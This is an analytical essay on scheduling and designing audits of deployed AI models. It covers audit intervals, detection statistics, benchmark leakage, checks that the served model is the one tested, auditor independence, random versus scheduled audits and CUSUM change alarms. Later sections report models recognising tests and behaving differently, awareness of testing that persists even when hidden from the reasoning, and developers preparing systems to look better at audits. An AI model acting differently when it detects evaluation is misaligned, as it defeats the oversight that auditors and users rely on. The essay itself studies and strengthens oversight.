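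In the simplest version, *K* is the cost of one audit and *T* is the interval in years, so audits cost *K*/*T* a year. Harmful changes arrive at an average rate of λ a year, which here means only the changes that matter. Each does harm at a rate of *h* a year until an audit finds it. A change is equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so it goes unnoticed for *T*/2 on average, as *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also finds for periodic inspection. The total yearly cost is

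*C* = *K*/*T* + λ × *h* × *T*/2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where the two slopes cancel, at *K*/*T*² = λ*h*/2, which gives

*T* = √(2*K* / (λ × *h*))

Suppose an audit costs $200,000, a harmful change does $10 million of damage a year, and one in ten of the 0.86 changes a year is harmful. Then λ is 0.086, and the best interval is √(400,000 / 860,000) = 0.68 years, or about eight months. Audits then cost $293,000 a year, the same as the expected harm, because the two are always equal at the best interval.

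Choosing an interval somewhat longer or shorter than the best one adds little to the total cost. Annual audits would bring the total to $630,000 a year, 7 percent above the minimum, and doubling or halving the best interval would add 25 percent. Because the formula takes a square root, errors in the estimates change the interval by a smaller proportion. If the harm were $1 billion a year instead of $10 million, the interval would shrink by a factor of ten, to 25 days. But a hundredfold uncertainty about harm is quite possible for a model that could help someone make a weapon, and the best interval could then be anywhere from 25 days to eight months.

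The calculation assumes that changes are rare within one interval, that every audit finds the fault and that the developer fixes it immediately. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* covers tests that can miss a failure. In the simple model, if each audit detects a fault with probability *d*, the average delay rises from *T*/2 to *T* × (1/*d* − 1/2). If audits find only half of the faults, they should take place every 4.7 months in the example, because some faults will survive the first audit or two.

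Auditing more often compensates for missed problems only if each audit's misses are independent of the others'. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o did not measure sycophancy, so running them twice as often would not have detected it.

The risk can also vary over time, so *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* replaces the fixed interval with a varying number of checks per unit of time. If harm is proportional to the length of the delay, the best spacing depends on the current failure rate in the same way as above. For example, if harmful changes are four times as likely in the month after a release, audits during that month should be twice as frequent. When nobody knows the probability of failure, which is closer to the position of most AI auditors, the paper's solution is the schedule whose worst possible result is least bad.

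For clocks, Levine proposes minimizing the cost of measurement multiplied by the expected error, whereas the inspection model adds the cost of checks to the cost of harm. If a clock's error follows a random walk, halving the number of checks halves their cost but raises the typical error by only 41 percent. The product therefore keeps falling as checks become less frequent, and the best interval is the longest that the tolerance allows. This method doesn't require a price on harm. It suits a clock whose errors within the tolerance do no damage, but would not suit an AI model if every harmful answer counts.

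### Learning the interval from past results

Calibration laboratories compare instruments such as thermometers and pressure gauges with more accurate standards. They rarely know in advance how fast an instrument drifts, so they choose the first interval between calibrations by judgement and adjust it based on the results. ILAC, which deals with laboratory accreditation, and OIML, which deals with legal standards of measurement, published the main international guide, *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007). It advises against keeping an interval fixed without review.

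The guide's simplest method is the "staircase". The laboratory lengthens the next interval if an instrument's error at a routine calibration is within, for example, 80 percent of the maximum permissible error, and shortens it if the error exceeds the maximum. This method takes little work and adapts quickly, but the guide warns against taking an interval to extremes, because a laboratory that discovers a fault late may have to withdraw many certificates or repeat many jobs.

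A control chart uses more of the information, because the laboratory plots each result against time, estimates both drift and scatter, and calculates the interval from them. The guide rates this method highly for reliability but describes it as very difficult to apply to complex instruments, since the laboratory must already know a good deal about how they vary. Another method counts hours of use, which makes sense for a thermocouple that wears out at high temperatures. A model's weights do not wear out with use, so counting updates would be a better equivalent than counting requests.

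Laboratories with large groups of similar instruments can pool pass and fail records. They generally choose a reliability target, which is the share of instruments that should still be within tolerance when they come back. If 180 of 200 gauges pass after a year, and failures arrive at a constant rate, that rate is −ln(0.90) = 0.105 a year. For a 95 percent target, the interval should be −ln(0.95)/0.105 = 0.49 years, or just under six months. The guide's reading list includes RP-1, a manual on calibration intervals from the measurement association now called NCSL International.

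NIST's own guidance (2019) sets a target of 95 percent for components that contribute between 1 and 25 percent of a measurement's uncertainty, and 99 percent for more important ones. At 0.86 changes a year, a 99 percent target would require an AI audit every four days if every change counted as a failure.

The guide has since been revised, and the current edition is ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of recalibration intervals of measuring equipment* (2022). OIML's *Revision of D 10* (2022) reports that the final draft kept a table comparing the methods, and that all 35 countries that took part in a preliminary ballot voted for it.

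These methods depend on testing the same physical instrument each time. A gauge that has passed five calibrations is still made of the same metal, so its small errors on those dates are evidence of how fast it drifts. Instruments of one type can also differ widely, so pooled records are a better guide to the group than to any one instrument. In one set of 200 oscillators that Cosart describes, the error after a day without correction ranged from 0.2 to 13.5 microseconds.

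A new model version is more like a replacement gauge than an old gauge returning for its next check. Five passed audits of an earlier version are some evidence that the developer trains and tests its models carefully, but they don't show how the new weights respond to dangerous requests. In its own tests, OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra less honest than its predecessor. If the staircase were applied mechanically, it would give each new version the long interval reached by an older one, just when a short interval is most useful.

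Audits are too infrequent for pass and fail records to show how likely a system is to pass. An auditor who wants to be 95 percent confident that a system has at least a 95 percent chance of passing needs 59 passes in a row, because a system with exactly that chance would pass 59 in a row just under 5 percent of the time (0.95^59). With one audit a year, that would take 59 years. DeepSeek switched the name "deepseek-chat" to a new model every nine weeks on average, so two successive annual audits would have tested models nearly six releases apart.

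## Does an audit reset a model as a time signal resets a clock?

An audit does not reset a model as a time signal resets a clock. The intervals worked out so far assume that a model's error is known and close to zero after an audit, as a clock's is after a time signal. But an audit measures only a sample of behaviour, its tests become outdated, and it doesn't repair anything. The system the auditor tested may also differ from the one customers use.

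### How many trials it takes to see a change

A radio time signal gives a clock's owner one number, which is far more precise than the owner needs. An auditor estimates many failure rates, each from a limited number of requests. Suppose that a system complies with 1 percent of a certain kind of dangerous request, and the auditor wants to notice if that figure has doubled by the next audit. If each audit makes *n* independent requests and the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the difference between the measured rates has a standard error of

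√([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*)

Statisticians conventionally accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and ask for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, which they call the test's power. To meet both conditions, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the power). Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2.8² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

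requests for each version of the system.

The smallest rise in the failure rate that an audit can reliably detect also sets a shortest useful interval between audits. If that rise is δ and the failure rate rises by *r* a month, a second audit could show the drift only after δ/*r* months. The table uses the earlier rate of a quarter of a percentage point a month for *r*.

| Failure rate rises from 1% to | Requests per audit | Shortest useful interval |
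|---|---|---|
| 3% | 770 | 8 months |
| 2% | 2,300 | 4 months |
| 1.5% | 7,700 | 2 months |
| 1.25% | 28,000 | 1 month |

Halving the interval takes three to four times as many requests. The condition is stricter than the earlier one for noisy time signals, which allowed audits of 8,000 requests at any interval between 1.2 and 2.8 months. Detecting a difference between two such audits with 80 percent power takes 2.7 months of drift, so only intervals between 2.7 and 2.8 months meet both conditions.

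Testing many behaviours increases the number of requests needed for each one, because the auditor has to correct for the extra false alarms, as Facchini did with nine effects. If the auditor divides a 5 percent false-alarm rate among 20 behaviours, detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent takes about 4,400 requests per behaviour, or 88,000 in total.

An auditor can use fewer requests by sending the same ones to both versions and counting only those whose outcome changed. About 780 requests are enough if the new version fails on every request the old one failed on and on an equal number of others. But if the two versions fail on entirely different requests, this method doesn't reduce the number needed, and the Gemma results suggest that their failures might barely overlap.

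Large jumps in a model's behavior are easy to detect. For example, with 80 runs of each model, an auditor would detect a rise as large as the one in serious violations from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. If most harmful changes come as jumps, auditors don't need the precision required to detect slow drift. The exception is a failure that is rare but catastrophic. An auditor who sees no failures in 2,300 requests can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.13 percent, which could still mean many failures in a service with millions of users.

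### Tests that leak and wear out

An audit's tests, like a time signal, also have to remain a fixed reference. Many of these tests are benchmarks, published sets of items with a standard scoring method, and they can end up in developers' training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such leaks in four base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole item and its reference answer when neither was in the input.

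ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9 percent. Marking every leaked item wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first of the four models to last. The correction is harsh, since ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway, but the original ranking can't be trusted.

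Keeping the tests secret may not be enough. Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks for AI agents, checks each solution with hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. During normal work it mentioned hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, so they suggest a leak but do not prove it.

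Test questions that leak into training data can raise a model's score by far more than a tolerance of one point. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a small model trained partly on three copies of six benchmarks. It scored an average of 10.8 points higher on them than the same model trained on a similar number of clean examples. These benchmarks measure ability, so the leak made the model look more capable. A leak from a safety test would make a model look safer, because the model could learn to refuse the auditor's 2,000 requests and still comply with 2 percent of new ones. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), contamination has grown over time, which shortens the period in which a benchmark is useful.

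A test can also stop distinguishing between the best models, even if it hasn't leaked. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest score yet seen, that sampling noise could explain the differences. They divide the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error to get *R*, then calculate an index of e^(−*R*²). An index of 0.7 or more, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors, counts as high saturation, and 29 of 60 benchmarks met that threshold. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated, although the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to draw a firm conclusion.

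Saturation is less of a problem when testing for deterioration. If every model refuses every request in a test, the test can't show which model is safest, but it would still show if a model began to comply. It would miss smaller changes, because a weakened model would fail last on the requests that every model refuses easily. Similarly, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that most of the remaining information in ability tests is in the few items that are still difficult and have not leaked. For the newest models, even finding such items is a problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

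### Holding the reference steady

Keeping the same test set ensures that a change in the result does not come from easier or harder questions, and it makes the paired comparison possible. But the auditor has to send the items to the developer's servers at every audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that developers promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test inputs and outputs without consent. It also suggests that auditors plant canary data, distinctive material whose appearance in a later model's output would reveal that someone had trained on the test.

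Hidden or newly written test items protect against memorisation. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested this by hiding parts of items, such as a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question, and asking models to fill them in. A model can't work out the exact wording of a wrong answer from the question, so a correct guess suggests that it has seen the item before. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly far less often on new items than on items from existing benchmarks. But new items may be harder or easier than the ones they replace, so the result is not directly comparable with last year's.

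Running an old model on a new test shows how much the test has changed. Suppose a system failed on 2 percent of last year's requests and its successor fails on 5 percent of a new set. If the old system fails on 4.5 percent of the new set, 2.5 points of the rise come from the harder test and 0.5 from the model. This requires the old system to be available and unchanged, and only one of the four models in Facchini's first run could still be called a year later. An open-weight model on the auditor's own computers is a safer choice, though the new requests may change its failure rate by a different amount than they change the audited system's.

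The best arrangement combines more than one of these. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. A model that improves only on the permanent set has probably learned that set's items. Re-running an old model can't reveal this, because the old model may never have seen the items that leaked to the new model.

People can also change how much risk they accept. If the limit falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, a system that still fails 2 percent of the time is now one percentage point over it, although the system hasn't changed. Nobody needs to test it again as long as the auditor published the failure rate and not just a pass. Timekeepers handle leap seconds in much the same way, by announcing the date and size of the change so that anyone can convert an older reading.

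Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" for the risk that people lose control of AI, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine that control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. If so, neither a fixed test set nor a larger sample would help, because the test would still measure the wrong thing, however precisely.

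### An audit does not repair anything

Setting a clock to the right time removes its error, and the owner knows this without waiting for the next signal. A developer whose model fails an audit has to go back to an earlier version, retrain the model or restrict what it does. Each of these fixes changes the deployed system again, so the developer can't assume the result is safe until someone has tested it.

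Restoring an earlier version of a model is the closest equivalent to resetting a clock, because the earlier version has a known record. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in April 2025. But the tools, filters and memory around the old weights may have changed since that version was audited. Pu and colleagues advise testing an update in the configuration that the developer will deploy, including any memory, and the same reasoning applies to a restored version. In the Hyperagents experiment, the fault was a stored instruction to skip a security check, so restoring the weights alone would have left it in place.

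Unlike resetting a clock, retraining a model on the requests it failed makes those requests an unfair test of whether the fault is gone. A model trained on its 40 failures may well pass all 2,000 requests next time, even if the fault persists in requests the auditor did not send. Pu and colleagues also want checks on whether a repaired model refuses too much or treats groups of people differently, since further training can alter more than the behaviour it was meant to fix.

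Choosing among repairs can mislead as well. Suppose a developer tries ten repairs and none works, so each repaired model still has a true failure rate of 2 percent. If each is tested on 2,000 requests, the best of the ten will show a failure rate of about 1.5 percent by luck alone. A developer who picks that one and quotes its score will report an improvement that did not happen. Pu and colleagues therefore say the final evaluation must be independent of the scores used to select the model.

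A restriction such as a new filter is quicker to install and easier to remove, but it can block legitimate requests, and people may get around it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that developers keep a set of tests built from past failures and release each change gradually, starting with a small share of traffic, with rules for reversing it automatically. The survey notes that this delays useful updates too, and suggests stricter rules for systems with powerful tools than for those that can only read.

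Auditing more often does little to make up for slow repairs. In the earlier cost example, audits every eight months kept the combined yearly cost of audits and harm to about $586,000, assuming the developer fixed each fault immediately. If every repair takes two months, faults cost another $143,000 a year. The best interval is still eight months, because the extra harm is the same however often the auditor comes.

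### Whether the audited system is the served one

An outside auditor of a hosted model cannot be sure that the model in use is the one they tested, whereas a navigator who carried a chronometer from the observatory to the ship knew it was the same instrument, even if it ran differently on board. In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, a set of 29 questions about what AI companies disclose after release. The nine providers they scored, all of which serve their own models, averaged 44 percent of the available points.

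The providers publish safety results. Seven of the nine give quantitative measures, and six compare one version with another. But the providers do not link these results to the system that answers a request. For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report does not state whether this is the system that produced the scores.

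Only Anthropic named the exact snapshot it had evaluated, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest among several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Naming a snapshot does not let outsiders match a served response to its evaluation, and none of the nine made this possible. An API reply usually includes a model name, but the provider supplies that name, and nothing in the reply proves it is correct.

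Terms of service make the gap harder to close. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid using its service for benchmarking, although Cohere had the highest score as a share of applicable points. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have clauses against building competing products, and they could plausibly apply these clauses to benchmarking too. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and benchmarking was one of the concerns, according to press reports.

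One person did the scoring, though a co-author then checked the evidence. Both used only public documents and ordinary API access. A zero therefore means that an outsider can't find the link. The company may still have a record of it, which an auditor with inside access might see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Starting at the second, auditors check that the tested system is the deployed one. At the lowest level, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them.

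Replicate's content hashes show that a stronger link is feasible. Replicate keeps old versions available, so an auditor can record the hash during the test and look for the same one a year later. The auditor still has to trust Replicate to run the version the hash identifies, but anyone who silently replaced a model under a fixed label would have to make a false statement, not just leave out the change.

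Cryptography could remove the need for that trust. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a particular model and later prove that a given reply came from it. For Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, checking a proof takes about 17 seconds, and producing one takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as the reply itself (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). That overhead is large, but in February *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that such proofs were still thousands of times slower than ordinary use.

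An auditor could demand proofs for only a random sample of past replies. Suppose a provider secretly sends 1 percent of requests to a different model. If the auditor samples 300 replies, there is a 95 percent chance that the provider will be unable to prove at least one of them. At 72 times the computing of an ordinary reply, the 300 proofs would take as much as about 22,000 replies, which is negligible for a large provider. This assumes that the provider can still prove a reply after sending it, and that the method works on models larger than Maverick. A proof about the model also does not cover the filters and routing around it, where many silent changes happen.

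### What independence requires

A time signal does not depend on the clock it resets, but an auditor of a commercial model usually depends on the developer for access, computing power and information. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, acknowledges that companies know their own systems best but concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, partly because people may judge their own work leniently. It also states that auditors must disclose what they examined and how, because otherwise nobody can compare one audit with another.

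The closest relationship so far is between Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access like that of employees. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplied six people with equipment and workspace, and kept the right to require some redactions.

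METR soon used a right of this kind in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The assessment concerned the pace of Anthropic's research, not the failure rate of a product, but an audit of a product could face the same kind of redaction. The assessment took eleven weeks and about fifteen interviews, and METR accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)).

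Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. METR also discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and the rules for accountants might require an auditor with such ties to step aside. The objection about access is the hardest to answer, because an auditor who can lose access after an unwelcome finding has a reason to be careful, even if nobody makes a threat.

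Brundage and colleagues propose addressing this with rules from financial auditing. Lead auditors would hold no direct stake in the company, no auditor would get too much of its income from one client, and people who moved between the auditor and the company would have to wait before working on an audit. Payment could not depend on the result, and at the higher levels of assurance it would have to come from someone other than the company. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse conclusion. Many of the people proposing these rules work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, so they have an interest in more auditing, but most of the rules would constrain auditors.

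The rules would also make audits more expensive. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the next. Raising the audit cost in the earlier example from $200,000 to $1 million, with everything else the same, would lengthen the best interval from eight months to eighteen. A deeper audit could therefore mean a longer wait before the next one, unless cheaper tests fill the gap.

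Other companies have not gone as far as Anthropic. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

An audit needs more than employee-level access to be independent in the way a time signal is. If the developer supplies the connection, even an auditor with no financial ties learns only about the system the developer chose, and can't tell whether customers get the same one. A simple check would be to send the same requests twice, once through the developer's connection and once through an ordinary account bought under another name. If the failure rates differ by more than chance would explain, the audit did not test the system that customers use. At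 six of the nine providers, that second set of requests might breach the terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall therefore combine their proposed triggers for re-evaluation with a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark a model in good faith and in the public interest.

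## Should the calendar, chance or an alarm set the date of an audit?

Combining all three works better than using any one alone. A calendar limits how long a system can go without an audit, random dates make it harder for the developer to prepare, and alarms bring the auditor in soon after a change. For the hypothetical chatbot below, using all three cuts the average time a harmful change goes unnoticed from six months to about three weeks, but testing costs two and a half times as much as an annual audit.

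### Fixed dates

A fixed date lets both sides plan. The auditor can hire people and write new tests, and the developer can set aside staff and keep a snapshot of the model unchanged during the audit. A fixed interval also sets a maximum gap between audits. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) gives the example of American aircraft, which need an inspection every 12 calendar months to fly legally.

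A developer who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. It could tighten its filters, train the model on the kinds of question the auditors are likely to ask, or hold back a risky update until they have left. If the tighter filters stay on for only two weeks, the audit describes the system as it was for about 4 percent of the year.

Companies testing their own models may already do something milder, which is to re-run tests under different conditions to get higher scores. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said this "can be done in a very tight timeframe". They suspected it in the case of GPT-6 Astra but did not prove it. They also complained that OpenAI's documentation for one test did not give the number of questions, and without such details an outsider can't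 tell whether the conditions were fair.

Preparing for an audit does no harm if the effects last. Varas and colleagues compare inspections to exams. Teachers tend to use surprise quizzes for material that students can cram the night before, and scheduled exams for material that takes months of study. A filter that a developer switches on for a week is like cramming. If the developer instead retrains the model to refuse dangerous requests and keeps that version in service, the announced audit has achieved its purpose.

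### Random dates

Varas and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when surprise inspections are worthwhile. In the model, a firm's product is either high or low quality, and this can change at any time. The firm's effort makes high quality more likely but never certain, and the regulator can't observe that effort directly. The firm's income depends on its reputation, meaning how likely the public thinks it is that quality is high. An inspection costs the regulator a fixed sum and reveals the true quality to everyone. There are no fines. The regulator commits in advance to the best inspection policy that keeps the firm working at full effort all the time.

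Effort today pays off only if the quality it produces lasts until the next inspection. A long wait makes it less valuable, both because quality may change in the meantime and because the firm would rather have income sooner. If the wait is *t*, the value of effort shrinks by a factor of e^(−ρ*t*), where ρ is the rate at which quality changes plus the firm's discount rate. The firm keeps working if, at every moment,

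average of e^(−ρ*t*) ≥ *g*

where the average is over all the dates on which the next inspection might fall, and *g* is higher the more effort costs. With fixed dates, the longest interval that satisfies this is

*T* = ln(1/*g*) / ρ

With random dates, the regulator inspects at a constant rate *m*, so that an inspection is equally likely on any day however long ago the last one was. The lowest rate that satisfies the condition is

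*m* = ρ × *g* / (1 − *g*)

One of the paper's numerical examples has ρ = 1.1 and *g* = 0.22. The first two rows of the table come from this example, with time measured in years.

| Policy | Average gap between inspections | Longest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Constant random rate | 3.2 years | No limit |
| Six quiet months, then random | 3.1 years | No limit |

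Random inspection keeps the firm working with fewer than half as many visits as fixed dates, because fixed dates provide more incentive than necessary for most of the interval. The factor e^(−ρ*t*), where *t* is the time until the next inspection, is 0.22 just after a fixed inspection, which is barely enough. By the day before the next one, it is almost 1, more than four times what is needed. With random dates, it averages exactly 0.22 every day.

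This comparison covers only incentives. A regulator may also want to know the quality for other reasons, such as helping parents choose a better school. It would learn nothing from a second inspection straight after the first, but its uncertainty then grows until removing it is worth the cost of another inspection, which leads to regular dates. Periodic review is therefore best when inspections are cheap or effort costs the firm little, because the inspections the regulator wants for information are then frequent enough to also keep the firm making an effort. Random inspection is best when effort or inspections are expensive, or when the information has no use beyond disciplining the firm.

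When incentives and information both matter, the best policy can combine fixed and random dates. After each inspection, the firm has a quiet period with no inspections. When it ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest on a list from which it draws names at random at a constant rate. In the table's example, with a quiet period of six months, the regulator must inspect 21 percent of firms as soon as the period ends, and the average gap is almost as long as with purely random dates. The length of the quiet period can also depend on the last result. British inspectors have returned to inadequate schools every two years and to outstanding ones every five.

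An AI audit has to tell customers the failure rate and give the developer a reason to keep it low. The right mix of random and scheduled audits depends on how quickly the developer can change what is being tested. Varas and colleagues find that when quality can change very fast, inspections should be purely random, because the firm could otherwise improve quality just for each inspection. A company can alter a filter or a system prompt within an hour, but removing a dangerous ability from a model's weights takes much longer. This suggests short checks at random times for filters and prompts, and scheduled audits for the weights.

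Some of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. No audit reveals a system's quality completely, and it is unclear how much of a developer's income depends on its audit results. If the regulator can impose limited fines, the authors expect the balance to shift towards fixed dates. The model also assumes the regulator can commit to a random plan. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, study a regulator that can't, and find periodic inspections are best, with a pause whenever the firm itself reports a problem. An AI auditor could make its commitment credible by drawing the dates by lot at the start of the year, publishing them in encrypted form and releasing the key at the end.

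Some evidence from other industries suggests that surprise inspections work. Varas and colleagues cite a study of American workplaces in which random safety inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4 percent compared with uninspected firms. This does not show that random inspections work better than scheduled ones.

Surprise audits have a disadvantage when the harmful change is an accident. Nobody at OpenAI intended to make GPT-4o sycophantic, so the threat of an inspection would not have prevented it. All that mattered was how soon someone noticed. If audits happen once a year on a fixed date, the average wait from a change to the next audit is six months. If they happen at random, at a constant average rate of one a year, the average wait is twelve months, because a change is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. The chance of waiting more than two years is 14 percent.

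An auditor could instead choose a random day in each calendar year. The average wait for the next audit is then seven months, and no gap can exceed two years. But a developer audited in January would know that it wouldn't be audited again until the following January at the earliest. Keeping the full audits on a schedule and adding small unannounced checks avoids this problem.

### A surprise for the developer but not for the model

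Full audits are hard to conduct unannounced because the auditor needs accounts, documents and interviews that only the developer can provide. A short check through an ordinary customer's account can be unannounced if the terms of service allow it.

Even then, the surprise affects only the people at the company. A model may recognise a test from the content of the request and behave differently, and an unannounced date doesn't make the test any harder to recognise. A model can learn to recognise tests as a side effect of training, without anyone intending it.

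Models can recognise tests fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best. Because the models were asked, these results don't establish that they notice tests unprompted or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines internal states instead, and reports that in six models these differ between test prompts and ordinary ones clearly enough for a simple classifier to separate them.

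It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, researchers at Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often, and that this makes them look safer than they are. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as usual. In its own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much drift as the others. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

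A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned, according to the news site Forkast, that the awareness might only have become harder to see. Montoya, Haskins and Adams show that this can happen in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained models to write code in a slightly different style during tests. When they then suppressed every mention of testing in the models' reasoning, some of the difference in style remained.

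When an auditor compares results from year to year, a change in how often the system recognises tests is a bigger problem than a constant rate of recognition. Suppose a system complies with 2 percent of the dangerous requests that it doesn't recognise as tests, and with none of those that it does. If it recognises 20 percent of the auditor's requests this year, the audit will measure a failure rate of 1.6 percent. If its successor recognises 60 percent next year, the audit will measure 0.8 percent. The failure rate appears to halve, although users get the same behaviour as before.

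More realistic test requests would help, such as ones adapted from real conversations with the users' consent. Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish recognition scores along with their safety results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider that result together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

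### Alarms

Varas and colleagues also find that bad news from outside, such as complaints and accidents, often justifies more frequent inspection. A change detector can cheaply supply such news about a served model every day, but someone still has to decide how large a reading is worth acting on.

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever one day's reading is very high. It misses small changes that persist, because no single day looks unusual. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive days. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for factory inspection.

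Suppose that a monitor sends the same 100 prompts every day and counts the replies that differ from those it recorded at the last audit. If nothing has changed, about 10 replies differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 3, and the auditor wants to notice a rise to 13. The chart uses the midpoint, 11.5. Each day it adds the count minus 11.5 to a running total, which it never allows to fall below zero:

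*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 11.5)

Here *x*ₜ is the count on day *t*. An ordinary day subtracts 1.5 on average, so the total stays near zero. After a change, a day adds 1.5 on average, so the total climbs. The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit, here 12. In the following run, the provider changes the model after day 3.

| Day | Replies that differ | Minus 11.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
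| 1 | 9 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 14 | +2.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 11 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 15 | +3.5 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 13 | +1.5 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 12 | +0.5 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 16 | +4.5 | 13.5 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off on the seventh day after the change. The highest count, 16, is only two standard deviations above normal, and a count that high would occur by chance about once in six weeks.

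A higher limit means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The next table assumes that daily counts are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution.

| Limit | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a rise to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 months | 6 days |
| 12 | 11 months | 8 days |
| 15 | 2.6 years | 10 days |
| 18 | 7 years | 12 days |

Each step adds two days to the delay but makes false alarms almost three times as rare, so a fairly high limit is usually worth the longer delay. A rule based on single days is much slower. If it gave one false alarm every 11 months, it would take an average of 25 days to detect the same change.

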